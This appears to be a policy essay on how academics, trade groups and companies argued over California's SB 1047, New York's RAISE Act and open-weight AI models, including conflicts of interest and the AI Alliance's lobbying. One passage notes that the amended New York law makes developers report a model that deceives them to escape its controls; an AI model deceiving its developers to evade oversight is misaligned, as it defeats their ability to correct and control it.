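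Li also predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. She conceded that academic models then fell below the threshold, but argued that the law would cover universities if governments funded them as generously as companies fund their laboratories. To be covered, a university would have to spend more than $100 million on computing for a single model, over twice what OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium offers all its members combined. In *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face raised a more practical possibility, that public bodies or coalitions of researchers might train covered models. But BLOOM, the largest such project described above, used only about a 250th of the computing threshold.

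Andreessen Horowitz's letter made existing models look closer to being regulated than they were. It counted three models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number under the law would at least triple within a year. But the 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to extra training of a model that the bill already covered, and no existing model was covered. The firm did have a point about how fast training was growing. It cited an estimate that the computing used for training grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, Meta's largest Llama model, at 3.8 × 10^25 operations, would have a successor above the bill's main threshold within a year, though few startups could pay to train a model that large.

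The think tanks that signed the letter published by the International Center for Law & Economics made almost the opposite complaint. They wrote that because computing gets cheaper, a competitor could train an equally large model six months later and escape the law entirely.

One part of the bill, CalCompute, would have helped universities directly by creating a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Even critics of the bill such as Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) praised the proposal. By the end of August the legislature had cut it to a feasibility study, so scholars who opposed the bill for the sake of academic research had less to lose from a veto than they had in the spring.

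The most durable academic objection concerned the science of testing. The University of California researchers criticised the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting". Two members of Congress, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), wrote that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were too underdeveloped to support such a restrictive law. They cited a paper attributing some apparent leaps in model ability to how researchers measured them.

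Supporters replied that the bill required reasonable care rather than any particular test, so the standard could improve with the science. They added that the leading developers had promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds and not to release models that exceeded them, which presupposes that they can measure risk at least roughly. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice also corrected a factual claim by the members of Congress, explaining that the bill did not require developers to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and that the agency had in any case published guidance in July.

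These answers counter the claim that developers could not comply, but they do not show that compliance would have made anyone safer. If nobody can reliably tell whether a model would help a novice make a pathogen, a jury will probably judge "reasonable care" by what other companies did. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that developers would therefore copy one another's safety methods and avoid new ones. His argument is better than most in the opposition's letters. The academics' reply, that liability would encourage research into better methods, is as speculative as his prediction.

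Another common claim was that companies would leave California, which computer scientists were less qualified to judge. The scholar with the most relevant expertise was AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy. She signed the letter supporting the bill and said that the region's companies would not leave over a reasonable rule with small compliance costs.

### How support for open source became opposition to the bill

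CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, correctly reported that Li and the University of California researchers opposed SB 1047. Other groups cited academics who had taken no position on the bill.

The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* cited 25 experts from industry, academia and civil society, and the more than 1,200 signatories of a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. The joint statement endorsed openness as a route to safety, but Mozilla published it in October 2023, more than three months before Wiener introduced the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo also cited the joint statement. The Alliance described how its member universities use open models, though using them does not commit a university to a view on the bill. The think tanks' letter listed academia among the groups that support open-source AI, in a paragraph on how SB 1047 would restrict it.

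A legislator should learn nothing about the bill from a citation of someone's general support for open source, because that person would have expressed the same support whether or not the bill was harmful. Some advocates of openness also supported the bill, including Lessig, who had founded Creative Commons, and Bengio, who called himself a lifelong supporter of open source. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, whose work depends on openness, asked Wiener for significant changes but did not ask legislators to reject the bill.

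A coalition of eight groups used academic authority even more loosely in R Street's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024). They cited "independent academic research" that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot learn new skills by themselves. But the bill was largely about people who might use a model to make weapons or attack infrastructure, which doesn't require the model to learn by itself. As evidence that academics from leading universities opposed the bill, the coalition cited a web page by the Context Fund, one of the eight signatories.

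Li's article had the widest reach. The eight members of Congress and Pelosi all cited it, and Pelosi said that California should enable "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate". The R Street coalition then quoted the members' letter, and OpenAI cited both that letter and Pelosi. By late August Newsom had several letters that seemed to confirm one another, though part of their content came from Li's article.

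### Li's company, and interests on the other side

Li also founded and ran World Labs, an AI startup. TIME put its value at $1 billion and reported that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in it. Fortune (2024) reported that it had raised $230 million. Li wrote that the bill would hurt the public sector, academia and "little tech", a group that included World Labs, but neither her article nor the author's note beneath it mentioned the company. The note didn't mention Stanford either.

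One of the journalist Garrison Lovely's main criticisms in *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* was that neither Fortune nor the congressional statements told readers that an investor campaigning against the bill had backed Fei-Fei Li's company. Pelosi had introduced Li as "California's top AI academic and researcher". TIME had published the connection about a week before Pelosi's statement, so Pelosi's staff could have found it.

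The bill posed little direct threat to World Labs, because a single covered training run would have used up nearly half of what the company had raised. Its interest was indirect, through its investor and through the open models that startups build on. Li had also long been concerned that universities lack computing power, and had raised the issue with President Biden. None of this shows that investors changed her mind, but legislators deserved to know about her ties to them. If legislators discount conflicts of interest as much as respondents did in the survey by Barrios and colleagues, disclosure would have cut their trust in her article by more than a quarter.

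Two other opponents listed only a university affiliation on the veto letter. Ion Stoica appeared as a Berkeley professor, although he had co-founded the AI company Databricks, and LeCun left out his post at Meta. Both companies release open-weight models.

The bill's supporters also had ties. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, advised Elon Musk's company xAI, and his centre received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with links to the effective altruism movement, which gives high priority to the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Y Combinator's chief executive dismissed the bill's supporters on those grounds. Wiener's office helped to place Bengio's article in Fortune, which disclosed this in a note at the end. Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who signed the academics' letter, were among the scholars who later criticised undisclosed conflicts of interest in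 AI policy writing. Grants from a safety charity, unlike shares in a startup, don't gain value when a bill fails, but a scholar whose research money depends on concern about catastrophe still has a reason not to play down that risk.

### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener had been revising the bill since the spring. In the summer, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed removing a "limited duty exemption", which would have let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by determining before training that a model would be safe. The AI Alliance had called the exemption unworkable but wanted the legislature to fix it rather than remove it. The largest changes came in mid-August, when the bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee.

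| Change | Who had raised the problem |
|---|---|
| Civil penalties replaced criminal ones for false statements to the state | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |
| The legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned new regulator | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Developers had to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Andreessen Horowitz; Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face |
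| The attorney general could no longer sue over poor safety practices before any harm, unless the threat was imminent | Anthropic |
| Fine-tuning shifted responsibility only if it cost more than $10 million | Open-source developers, Andreessen Horowitz |

Under the bill, the offence was perjury, which meant lying to the state about a model's design or testing. Y Combinator's letter had wrongly claimed that developers could go to jail simply for failing to foresee misuse of their software. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that company officers would have to swear to risk estimates that nobody could make precisely.

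Not all the amendments favoured industry. Auditors who knowingly made false statements would now face civil penalties, according to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and a Board of Frontier Models remained in the bill. But giving up early lawsuits was a serious concession, because the state would usually have had to wait for a disaster before punishing the carelessness that led to it. Wiener said he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry, according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024).

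Anthropic was the only prominent critic whose position visibly softened after the amendments. Lofgren and Eshoo praised "great improvements" but still opposed the bill. The R Street coalition accepted that the amendments were made in good faith, but said they could not fix the bill's fundamental fault of regulating the development of models instead of their misuse. In a later statement on a possible veto, the AI Alliance repeated its concerns from May and mentioned none of the changes.

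Hendrycks had predicted that venture capitalists would oppose the bill whatever it contained. The record is consistent with that prediction, but also with a sincere objection to any law aimed at models. Ng had argued all along that legislators should regulate applications, because a model, like an electric motor, has far more good uses than bad ones. Amendments could not satisfy someone who held that view, and Wiener gained few allies when he gave up enforcement powers.

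Senator Scott Wiener kept his majorities for SB 1047. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, according to his office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, and the Senate gave its final approval by 29 to 9.

### Which arguments the governor adopted

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, accepting some of the opponents' arguments and rejecting others outright in his message to the Senate (Newsom, 2024).

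| Argument against the bill | Who made it | Newsom's message |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and computing power are poor measures of danger | Li | Adopted |
| The law should look at how people use a model | Ng, the AI Alliance, the R Street coalition | Adopted |
| The evidence is not ready | Lofgren and Eshoo, University of California researchers | Adopted in part |
| Only the federal government should act | OpenAI | Rejected |
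| The harms are theoretical | The R Street coalition | Rejected |
| The bill would damage open models and university research | Li, the AI Alliance, University of California researchers | Not mentioned |

Governor Newsom warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. That is an argument for covering more developers, whereas Andreessen Horowitz had complained that the bill would soon cover too many. Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This criticism was weak because the bill's duties concerned catastrophic harm, and a developer would have had nothing extra to do when a customer used a covered model to summarise an email.

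Newsom took a middle position on the need for evidence. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, but he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He also wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the argument that united the academic opponents, that the bill would harm open models and the researchers who depend on them. He may have meant his general remarks about innovation to cover it, or it may have reached him mainly through the members of Congress who repeated it. He had also expressed doubts in May, before most of the letters were sent, when he told an audience that California must not "over regulate" in pursuit of "a shiny object". On the day of the veto, he named Li, whose article had done most to spread the argument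 about open models, to help lead the expert group that would advise him on a replacement.

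## How did universities come to be part of a campaign against New York's RAISE Act?

The AI Alliance told New York legislators that it represented "academic experts" but named none, whereas opponents of California's SB 1047 a year earlier could name professors who had written against that bill. The Alliance then advertised against the RAISE Act while New York University, Cornell and Carnegie Mellon were among its members. Most universities that explained why they had joined cited research and ethics. None appears to have taken a public position on the RAISE Act, before or after the governor signed it.

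### What the universities signed up for

IBM and Meta launched the Alliance on 5 December 2023 with more than 50 other organisations. Weiss's *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance* (2023) described it as a challenge to the dominant AI companies and noted that Intel, Sony and Dell had joined. More than a dozen of the founding members, about a quarter of the total, were universities. *IBM and Meta Launch Global AI Alliance with Dozens of Partners* (Campus Technology, 2023) lists Cornell, Dartmouth, NYU, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Berkeley's computing college among the American ones.

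The universities' announcements show what they expected from the Alliance. Dartmouth (2023) wrote of open science, ethical development and partnerships that would spread its research. It expected the Alliance to begin with working groups, a governing board and project standards, and did not mention lobbying. Notre Dame hoped to bring "a distinctive voice" to discussions of ethical technology. Louisiana State University joined groups on skills and education and on applications, and its chief data officer looked forward to a wider network for the faculty (Baton Rouge Business Report, *The elite AI Alliance has a new member*).

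The Alliance was open about its interest in policy, however. In February 2024 it announced an AI Policy Advocacy working group, which would publish members' opinions and represent people who rely on open-source AI. The University of Pennsylvania's engineering school signed up for this group at once, and also for a second one on safety tools, according to *Penn Engineering Joins AI Alliance* (Wojcik, 2024). The policy group's page, *AI Policy Advocacy Working Group*, invited individuals as well as organisations to its fortnightly meetings and listed the statement against SB 1047 among its publications.

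By 2025, any member university could have known that the Alliance lobbied against safety bills. But even Penn Engineering had agreed only to join a discussion group, and it did so more than a year before the Alliance wrote to New York's legislators.

### Two organisations with one name

On 20 June 2025, ten days after that letter, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had incorporated as two non-profits, a charity and a trade association. It set up both because American tax law lets a charity lobby only as a limited part of its work but allows a trade association to make lobbying its main activity.

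| | AI Alliance Community | AI Alliance Association |
|---|---|---|
| Type of body | Charity, under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code | Trade association, under section 501(c)(6) |
| Main purpose | Research, education and open-source projects | Policy advocacy and industry standards |
| Cost of membership | Free, but members contribute time or resources | $1,250 to $75,000 a year |
| Co-chairs in June 2025 | IBM and Meta | IBM and Meta |
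| Other board members in June 2025 | BrightQuery, Common Crawl, MLCommons, ETH Zurich | Aitomatic, ServiceNow |

The only university on either board was ETH Zurich, in Switzerland, which sat on the research board. In June 2025, the same two companies chaired both boards, although the AI Alliance describes the Association as a partner that "independently acts" for the AI industry. By August 2026, according to the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page, one IBM executive, Anthony Annunziata, chaired the Community and was the only listed member of the Association's board. Yann LeCun, who had left Meta to found a startup, AMI Labs, but was still a professor at NYU, sat on the Community's board.

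Universities also have little formal say over what the Alliance tells legislators. A steering committee of 20 members, some of them universities, advises on strategy and projects. The AI Alliance's published governance rules assign "policy lobbying" to the Association and don't describe any vote by the wider membership on policy positions. By July 2026 the AI Alliance was offering members in its highest fee tier seats on the Association's policy steering committee, and members in the next tier a vote for that committee. Universities that had joined the Community for free got neither a seat nor a vote.

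Larger companies that pay for membership in the AI Alliance may publish one to four "perspective pieces" a year, depending on the fee, and the Alliance tells them they can delegate the writing "to anyone, e.g. academic". This may just mean that a company asks a research partner to write an article, but readers who saw only a professor's name would not know that the company's dues had paid for the space. There is no sign that anyone used the arrangement against the RAISE Act.

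### A letter on behalf of unnamed experts

The Association wrote to the leaders of both chambers on 10 June 2025, two days before the legislature passed the bill. The AI Alliance (2025) said in the letter that it represented the open-source AI community, "including model providers, developers, academic experts, and nonprofits". Only the Association signed the letter, which does not list members or the experts being represented.

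Most of the objections in the Alliance's letter came from the campaign against SB 1047. They were that developers cannot foresee what others will do with published weights, that they would stop releasing open models, and that computation is a poor measure of danger. The Alliance added that the bill would amount to a "de facto ban" on releasing large open models in New York. It also predicted that developers would forbid the state's companies to use their free models, leaving those companies to pay for alternatives or use outdated ones. None of these objections is about universities. The academics appear only in the list of people for whom the Alliance claimed to speak, so they made the letter more credible but contributed no evidence.

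The claim may have had some basis. Academics were free to join the advocacy group, and some may have helped to write the letter or approved of it. Legislators could not tell whether any had, because the Alliance named nobody they could question. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals that publishes news, treated the letter as the industry's own. In its report on the bill's passage, it counted the AI Alliance Association among "industry advocates".

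### The campaign page and the university exemption

After the legislature passed the bill, the Alliance put up a web page asking New Yorkers to oppose it. The Alliance's trade association had signed the letter, but the page came from its Community, which universities can join for free. The AI Alliance's *Don't let the RAISE Act drive New York's innovators, researchers, and businesses* described the Community as a charity of more than 190 companies, academic institutions and non-profits. According to a footnote, the tax authorities had not yet granted it charitable status, although the June announcement had called it a registered charity.

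The choice of name matters because the Alliance's governance rules assign lobbying to the Association. A reader would have taken the page for the view of a broad research community, but the published structure gave most of that community no say in it. The page was not necessarily improper, since the Alliance lists "advocacy" among the Community's purposes and charities may lobby within limits.

The bill posed little threat to universities themselves, as the Alliance conceded on the same page, because they were exempt "when engaging in academic research". The Alliance used this exemption to argue against the bill. It complained that the bill did not address dangers that academics' models might pose, and warned that company laboratories might leave the state or stop working with New York universities.

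The complaint about dangerous academic models fits badly with the rest of the page, where the Alliance dismissed the harms covered by the bill as "hypothetical". The warning about collaborations is more plausible, since company laboratories do much of their work with academics. But the Alliance did not name any company that planned to end a partnership or any university that feared losing one.

The page also made the bill look broader than it was. According to the Alliance, the bill would cover developers who spent more than $5 million in computing on a frontier model, or on one distilled from it. A footnote gave the correct definition, in which an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million and the $5 million figure applied only to distilled models. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) explains that the bill's duties applied only to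 developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that had spent $6 million distilling one model, and nothing else, would therefore have had no duties under the bill, though the page's main text implied that it would.

The Alliance also described foreign developers as out of scope. But according to the bill's summary, it covered any frontier model deployed or operating in New York, which would include a foreign model that met the spending thresholds. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that the governor's later rewrite removed requirements that would have applied to future models from foreign developers such as the Chinese company DeepSeek.

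### The advertisements, and the silence that followed

The Alliance began advertising on 23 November 2025, less than four weeks before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill. In *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, an article for the technology news site The Verge, Field (2025) used Meta's public ad library to estimate that the campaign cost $17,000 to $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people. Under the title "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", the Alliance warned that the bill would slow an industry that employs 400,000 New Yorkers.

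Other opponents spent much more than the Alliance. The American Innovators Network, backed by Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. By October it had also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the bill, and the ads had appeared more than six million times. The super PAC Leading the Future was attacking Alex Bores, the State Assembly member who had sponsored the bill and was running for Congress. Of the three groups, only the Alliance had universities among its members.

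Field asked nine institutions whether they knew they had inadvertently been part of an advertising campaign against the bill. They were NYU, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State, Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of the University of Pennsylvania and Yale. Only Northeastern replied, and it had not commented by the time the article came out on 23 December. Hochul had signed the bill by then.

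Field's article supports a narrower conclusion than its headline, which described universities as part of the push against the bill. The advertisement Field quoted was about jobs and did not mention academics, so viewers would have connected it with universities only if they knew who belonged to the Alliance. The Alliance relied much more directly on academic standing in its letter and on its campaign page. The universities' silence is also ambiguous, because a press office may ignore a question if the university agrees with the campaign, if its staff don't know about it, or if the question arrives in the week before Christmas.

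Field also listed universities' ties to AI companies, though most of these had little to do with the campaign. Northeastern's agreement with Anthropic gave 50,000 students and staff access to Claude, and Dartmouth had recently announced its own partnership with the company. OpenAI had funded a journalism ethics project at NYU, and a Carnegie Mellon professor sat on OpenAI's board. But Field did not name Anthropic or OpenAI as Alliance members, and Anthropic had publicly backed California's SB 53 that year. These agreements may give universities a reason to avoid disputes about AI law in general, but they do not explain why the universities belonged to an association led by IBM and Meta.

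The simplest explanation is that membership costs a university nothing and leaving takes effort, so its name stays on the list unless someone objects. A university could avoid this by joining only on condition that the Alliance leave it out of policy work.

The Alliance has since planned more campaigns of the same kind. By July 2026 the Association was telling possible members that opponents of open AI were "well-organized and well-funded". It said dues would pay for a campaign of press coverage, "expert-voice" and public sign-on letters.

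### Who spoke in their own names

At least one New York academic, Syracuse University management professor Cameron Miller, argued publicly against the bill. In amNewYork's *AI Research and Investment Face Regulatory Headwinds if RAISE Act Becomes Law*, he wrote that the university exemption was too vague to protect academics' research with companies. He cited a project by Google DeepMind and Yale that had found a possible new approach to treating cancer. If the law made companies wary of New York, he argued, they might choose partners in other states.

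Miller made the same argument as the Alliance, but a legislator could call him, ask about his evidence and check his interests. He wrote of models delayed "as they await government approval", but the bill had no approval step. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, and the state could have penalised them afterwards. He also did not explain why a company would drop a cancer project over duties concerning mass casualties and billion-dollar damage. His concern about vague wording was more reasonable, since the bill exempted universities but not the companies they worked with.

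Trade groups also opposed the bill under their own names. R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* had nine signatories, including free-market think tanks and associations of technology companies such as BSA, CCIA, NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, but no universities. The letter was evidently about an early draft, since the signatories objected to yearly independent audits and to fines based on a developer's computing budget and headcount. The version the legislature passed had fixed maximum fines instead.

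The trade groups also used universities to argue against the bill, pointing to an exemption that covered Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that provides computing power for university research. They asked why any powerful models should be exempt if such models were dangerous. The question is fair in principle, but legislators may have reasoned that a public research project would not sell a model to millions of people, and that the state already had a say in how it was run.

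Legislators received 79 letters about the bill, and 73 supported it. Its supporters included labour groups, startups, investors and AI experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, and a group of more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it unchanged. Polls showed 84% of New Yorkers in favour. The letter count exaggerates the difference in support, because one letter can represent nine organisations or one person, and advocacy groups on either side can encourage supporters to write. Poll results on an unfamiliar bill also depend heavily on the wording. Still, legislators could weigh the named experts who supported the bill against the Alliance's unnamed ones, and both chambers passed it.

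### The bill that passed and the law that followed

Hochul then asked for chapter amendments. According to MultiState, she has obtained them on about one in seven of the bills sent to her, more than any earlier governor. No rule requires the legislature to pass the changes after she signs a bill, but it has never broken such an agreement.

In December, Governor Hochul returned the RAISE Act with the original text crossed out and wording close to SB 53's in its place. She and the legislature at first seemed to be at a stalemate. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that legislative leaders then won back some provisions before she signed the bill on 19 December. These included the sponsors' 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

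The legislature passed the agreed changes as S. 8828, and Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026. *S. 8828* repeals the original article, which legislators approved in June 2025, and replaces it with a new one. The table compares the two versions.

| Provision | Bill passed in June 2025 | Law as amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No prohibition |
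| Safety plan | Must describe protections that would appropriately reduce the risk | Developer must publish and follow its own framework |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable even if nobody has yet come to harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
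| Developers with the main duties | Those that have spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models | Those with a frontier model and more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Casualties that define the worst harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The release prohibition was the largest loss. Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) lists it beside a duty to put safeguards in place. Together, these provisions would have made a developer's safety plan a limit on what it could sell. Under the bill as passed, if a company's own tests found that a new model gave a novice serious help with a biological weapon, releasing the model without fixing the problem could have cost the company up to $10 million. The amended law requires the company to publish a summary of the assessment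 and follow its own framework, but does not forbid the release if that framework allows it.

The change in what developers must report makes the unchanged deadline less useful. If someone stole a model's weights on a Monday, the original bill would have required the developer to tell the state by about Thursday. Under the amended law, the 72 hours may never start, because nobody has yet been harmed. Field reported that Hochul had lengthened the deadline, but the enacted text keeps it at 72 hours.

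The San Francisco Public Press overstated its case in a different direction when it described the new reporting rule as covering only incidents that have already caused harm, although it mentioned an exception for catastrophic risk. Under the statute's more precise wording of that exception, a developer must report a model that deceives it in order to escape its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody has been hurt, but the developer has to judge the size of the risk itself.

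The newspaper's article, a main source on how the law changed, was supported by a grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporting on AI. The grant is a reason to check the article's judgements, as a company's grant would be. Its account of the fines, the weights clause and the release prohibition matches the statute. Its claim that the amended law has nearly the same effect as California's is less certain, because New York added an enforcement structure that California lacks, though about 95% of the industry-friendly provisions match California's text.

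*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a new office that will oversee developers and can write binding rules. The office sits in the Department of Financial Services, which has long experience of regulating cybersecurity. California's law gives its agency no such broad power. Large developers must register with the New York office, name their main owners and pay a share of its running costs. The office may be able to use its rule-making power to restore some of the detail that the rewrite removed, but it could hardly bring back a release prohibition that the legislature repealed.

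Hochul explained the rewrite in a memorandum accompanying her signature, writing that the original bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The Alliance had also complained of vague standards, but the trade groups and Miller had too, so the similarity does not show whose objection influenced her.

The San Francisco Public Press reported that the original RAISE Act would take effect unless Hochul signed the amendments before 19 March. She signed them on 27 March, so the stricter original may formally have been in force for about a week.

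The law kept the exemption for universities, which covers accredited colleges in New York State to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. Empire AI has a separate exemption. Alliance members in other states, such as Notre Dame, do not qualify, but this hardly matters because the law does not apply to anyone who only uses, hosts or builds on other people's models, as most academic laboratories do.

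In November 2026 New York announced a centre at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York, to test frontier AI systems independently (Daws, *New York launches frontier AI centre at SUNY Binghamton*, 2026). The centre, to be called the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, will use Empire AI's computers (News 12, *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems*, 2026). The University at Buffalo, which belongs to the same state system, has been a member of the AI Alliance since February 2024.

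## What is right in the argument from openness, and whom does it serve?

The case for open models that the AI Alliance made to New York's legislators reached Washington in July 2026 with far more companies behind it. On 24 July a group led by Nvidia and Microsoft published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the letter.

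The companies were reacting to Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese startup Moonshot AI had unveiled a week earlier and that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Policymakers in Washington then raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. The threat was credible because the government had already forced Anthropic to take two closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline under an export-control order, according to Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026).

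The signatories were therefore arguing mainly against a ban. They did not mention state safety laws or the FRONTIER Act, introduced the day before. But the phrase "premature restrictions" could also cover a duty to test or withhold a model, and companies have used the same arguments against such duties. An argument that works against a ban may be weak against a duty to publish a safety plan.

### Who signed, and what they gain

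The letter initially had 25 signatories, which did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, DIGIT reported. Cybersecurity Dive later counted 76, and Microsoft listed more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

No university signed the letter, though its signatories named universities among the organisations that could build on open models without training their own, and asked for more computing power for researchers. The signatories closest to academia were non-profits and research groups such as LMSYS, which Berkeley researchers helped to start, and EleutherAI. The letter was in one respect more honest than the Alliance's letter to New York, because its signatories didn't claim to speak for academics and a legislator could look up every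 name. But the total overstates how many independent organisations signed, since GitHub signed alongside its owner, Microsoft, and Red Hat alongside its owner, IBM.

| Signatories | Examples | What they gain from open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Nvidia, AMD, Intel | Customers who run models themselves need chips |
| Cloud companies | Microsoft, Amazon, CoreWeave | Most users rent computers to run the larger models |
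| Distributors and tools | Hugging Face, Ollama, LM Studio | People need somewhere to find models and software to run them |
| Firms that build on models | Notion, Replit, Uber | Lower costs and less dependence on one supplier |
| Investors | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator | Cheaper inputs for the startups they own |
| Research groups | EleutherAI, LMSYS | Models that they can study and modify |
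| Developers that sell mainly closed models | Google, OpenAI | Less obvious |

A company's source of revenue helps to predict its position, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out, but the last row is an exception. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. However, OpenAI and Google each release some open models, and signing was a small step for them because the letter required nothing of them. The day before the letter, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, clearly implied that he opposed a ban, according to Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026).

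### Three other positions

Dario Amodei replied on 27 July in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that Anthropic had never asked for a ban and that open models without dangerous abilities were a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted the government to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

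Anthropic would have to pass those tests too, but it could also benefit from them. If open models failed more often, their developers would lose sales to companies like Anthropic. Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, have warned that this kind of scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture.

In September, academics made their own appeal through the Open Forum for AI, which Carnegie Mellon leads, for more investment and cooperation across universities, industry and government to develop open models in the United States. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, helped to draft the statement. Its *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) based its support on competition, local control and lower costs, which were also the companies' main reasons.

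The Forum's membership is easier to assess than the Alliance's. Open Forum for AI (2025) told the federal government in a submission that its members include the open-source offices of George Washington University, Georgia Tech, the University of Texas at Austin and North Carolina A&T, along with non-profits and individual fellows from industry and government. A legislator therefore knows whom to ask, although an open-source office cannot commit a whole faculty.

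The Business Software Alliance (BSA), the trade group that had helped found the European copyright alliance, urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026). It had set out its reasoning in August in *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (BSA, 2026), which included the principle "Tie responsibility to conduct, not release". BSA does accept some rules for frontier models. In July, it asked a Senate committee for narrow safeguards against national security risks and for a single federal standard that would override state laws (BSA, 2026).

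BSA and Anthropic disagree about when the law should apply. If responsibility depends only on how an organisation uses a model, the developer has no duty to test the model before publishing it. Amodei thinks developers must test models before release, because the developer of an open model cannot act afterwards.

### How "open" came to mean downloadable

Scientists call research open when others can read it, inspect the data and repeat the work. Software is open-source when its licence lets anyone use, study, change and share its source code. The Forum's 2025 submission treated both as one principle, which also covered open education and open data.

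The July signatories appealed to the same history, starting with the "open-source software pioneers" of the 1980s, though campaigners then spoke of free software and the term "open source" dates from 1998. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers can read source code to see what a program will do, but they can't read a model's weights this way, since these are billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. A developer can also publish the weights without revealing the training data.

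| What the developer or scientist publishes | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|
| Open science: methods, data and results | Repeat the experiment and check the conclusion |
| Open-source software: source code | Read, change and rebuild the program |
| Open-weight model: weights, often with some documentation | Run the model, probe it and train it further |
| Open-source AI as the Open Source Initiative defines it: weights, code, and the data or a detailed description of it | Also build a substantially equivalent model |

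The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in October 2024, and a group of Carnegie Mellon faculty endorsed it under their own names in the *CMU OSAID Statement* (2024). Most of the best-known downloadable models do not meet the definition. Industry groups have since become more careful with the term. In *NTIA Report Recognizes Role of Open-Source AI* (2024), BSA welcomed a government report on open model weights by praising "open-source AI models", but by 2026 it was writing about "open-weight models".

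James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, agreed with the instinct behind the July letter but called weights without data or code "open distribution". A scholar with only the weights can't study how training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or test a new design at full scale. The institute wants developers to also release the code and either the training data or an auditable account of it, as required by the top class of a framework from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. The Linux Foundation signed the July letter. Three days earlier, its board chair had written that whether "open" covers the weights alone was still being decided (Ruff (2026), in *From Campus to Community Part 3*).

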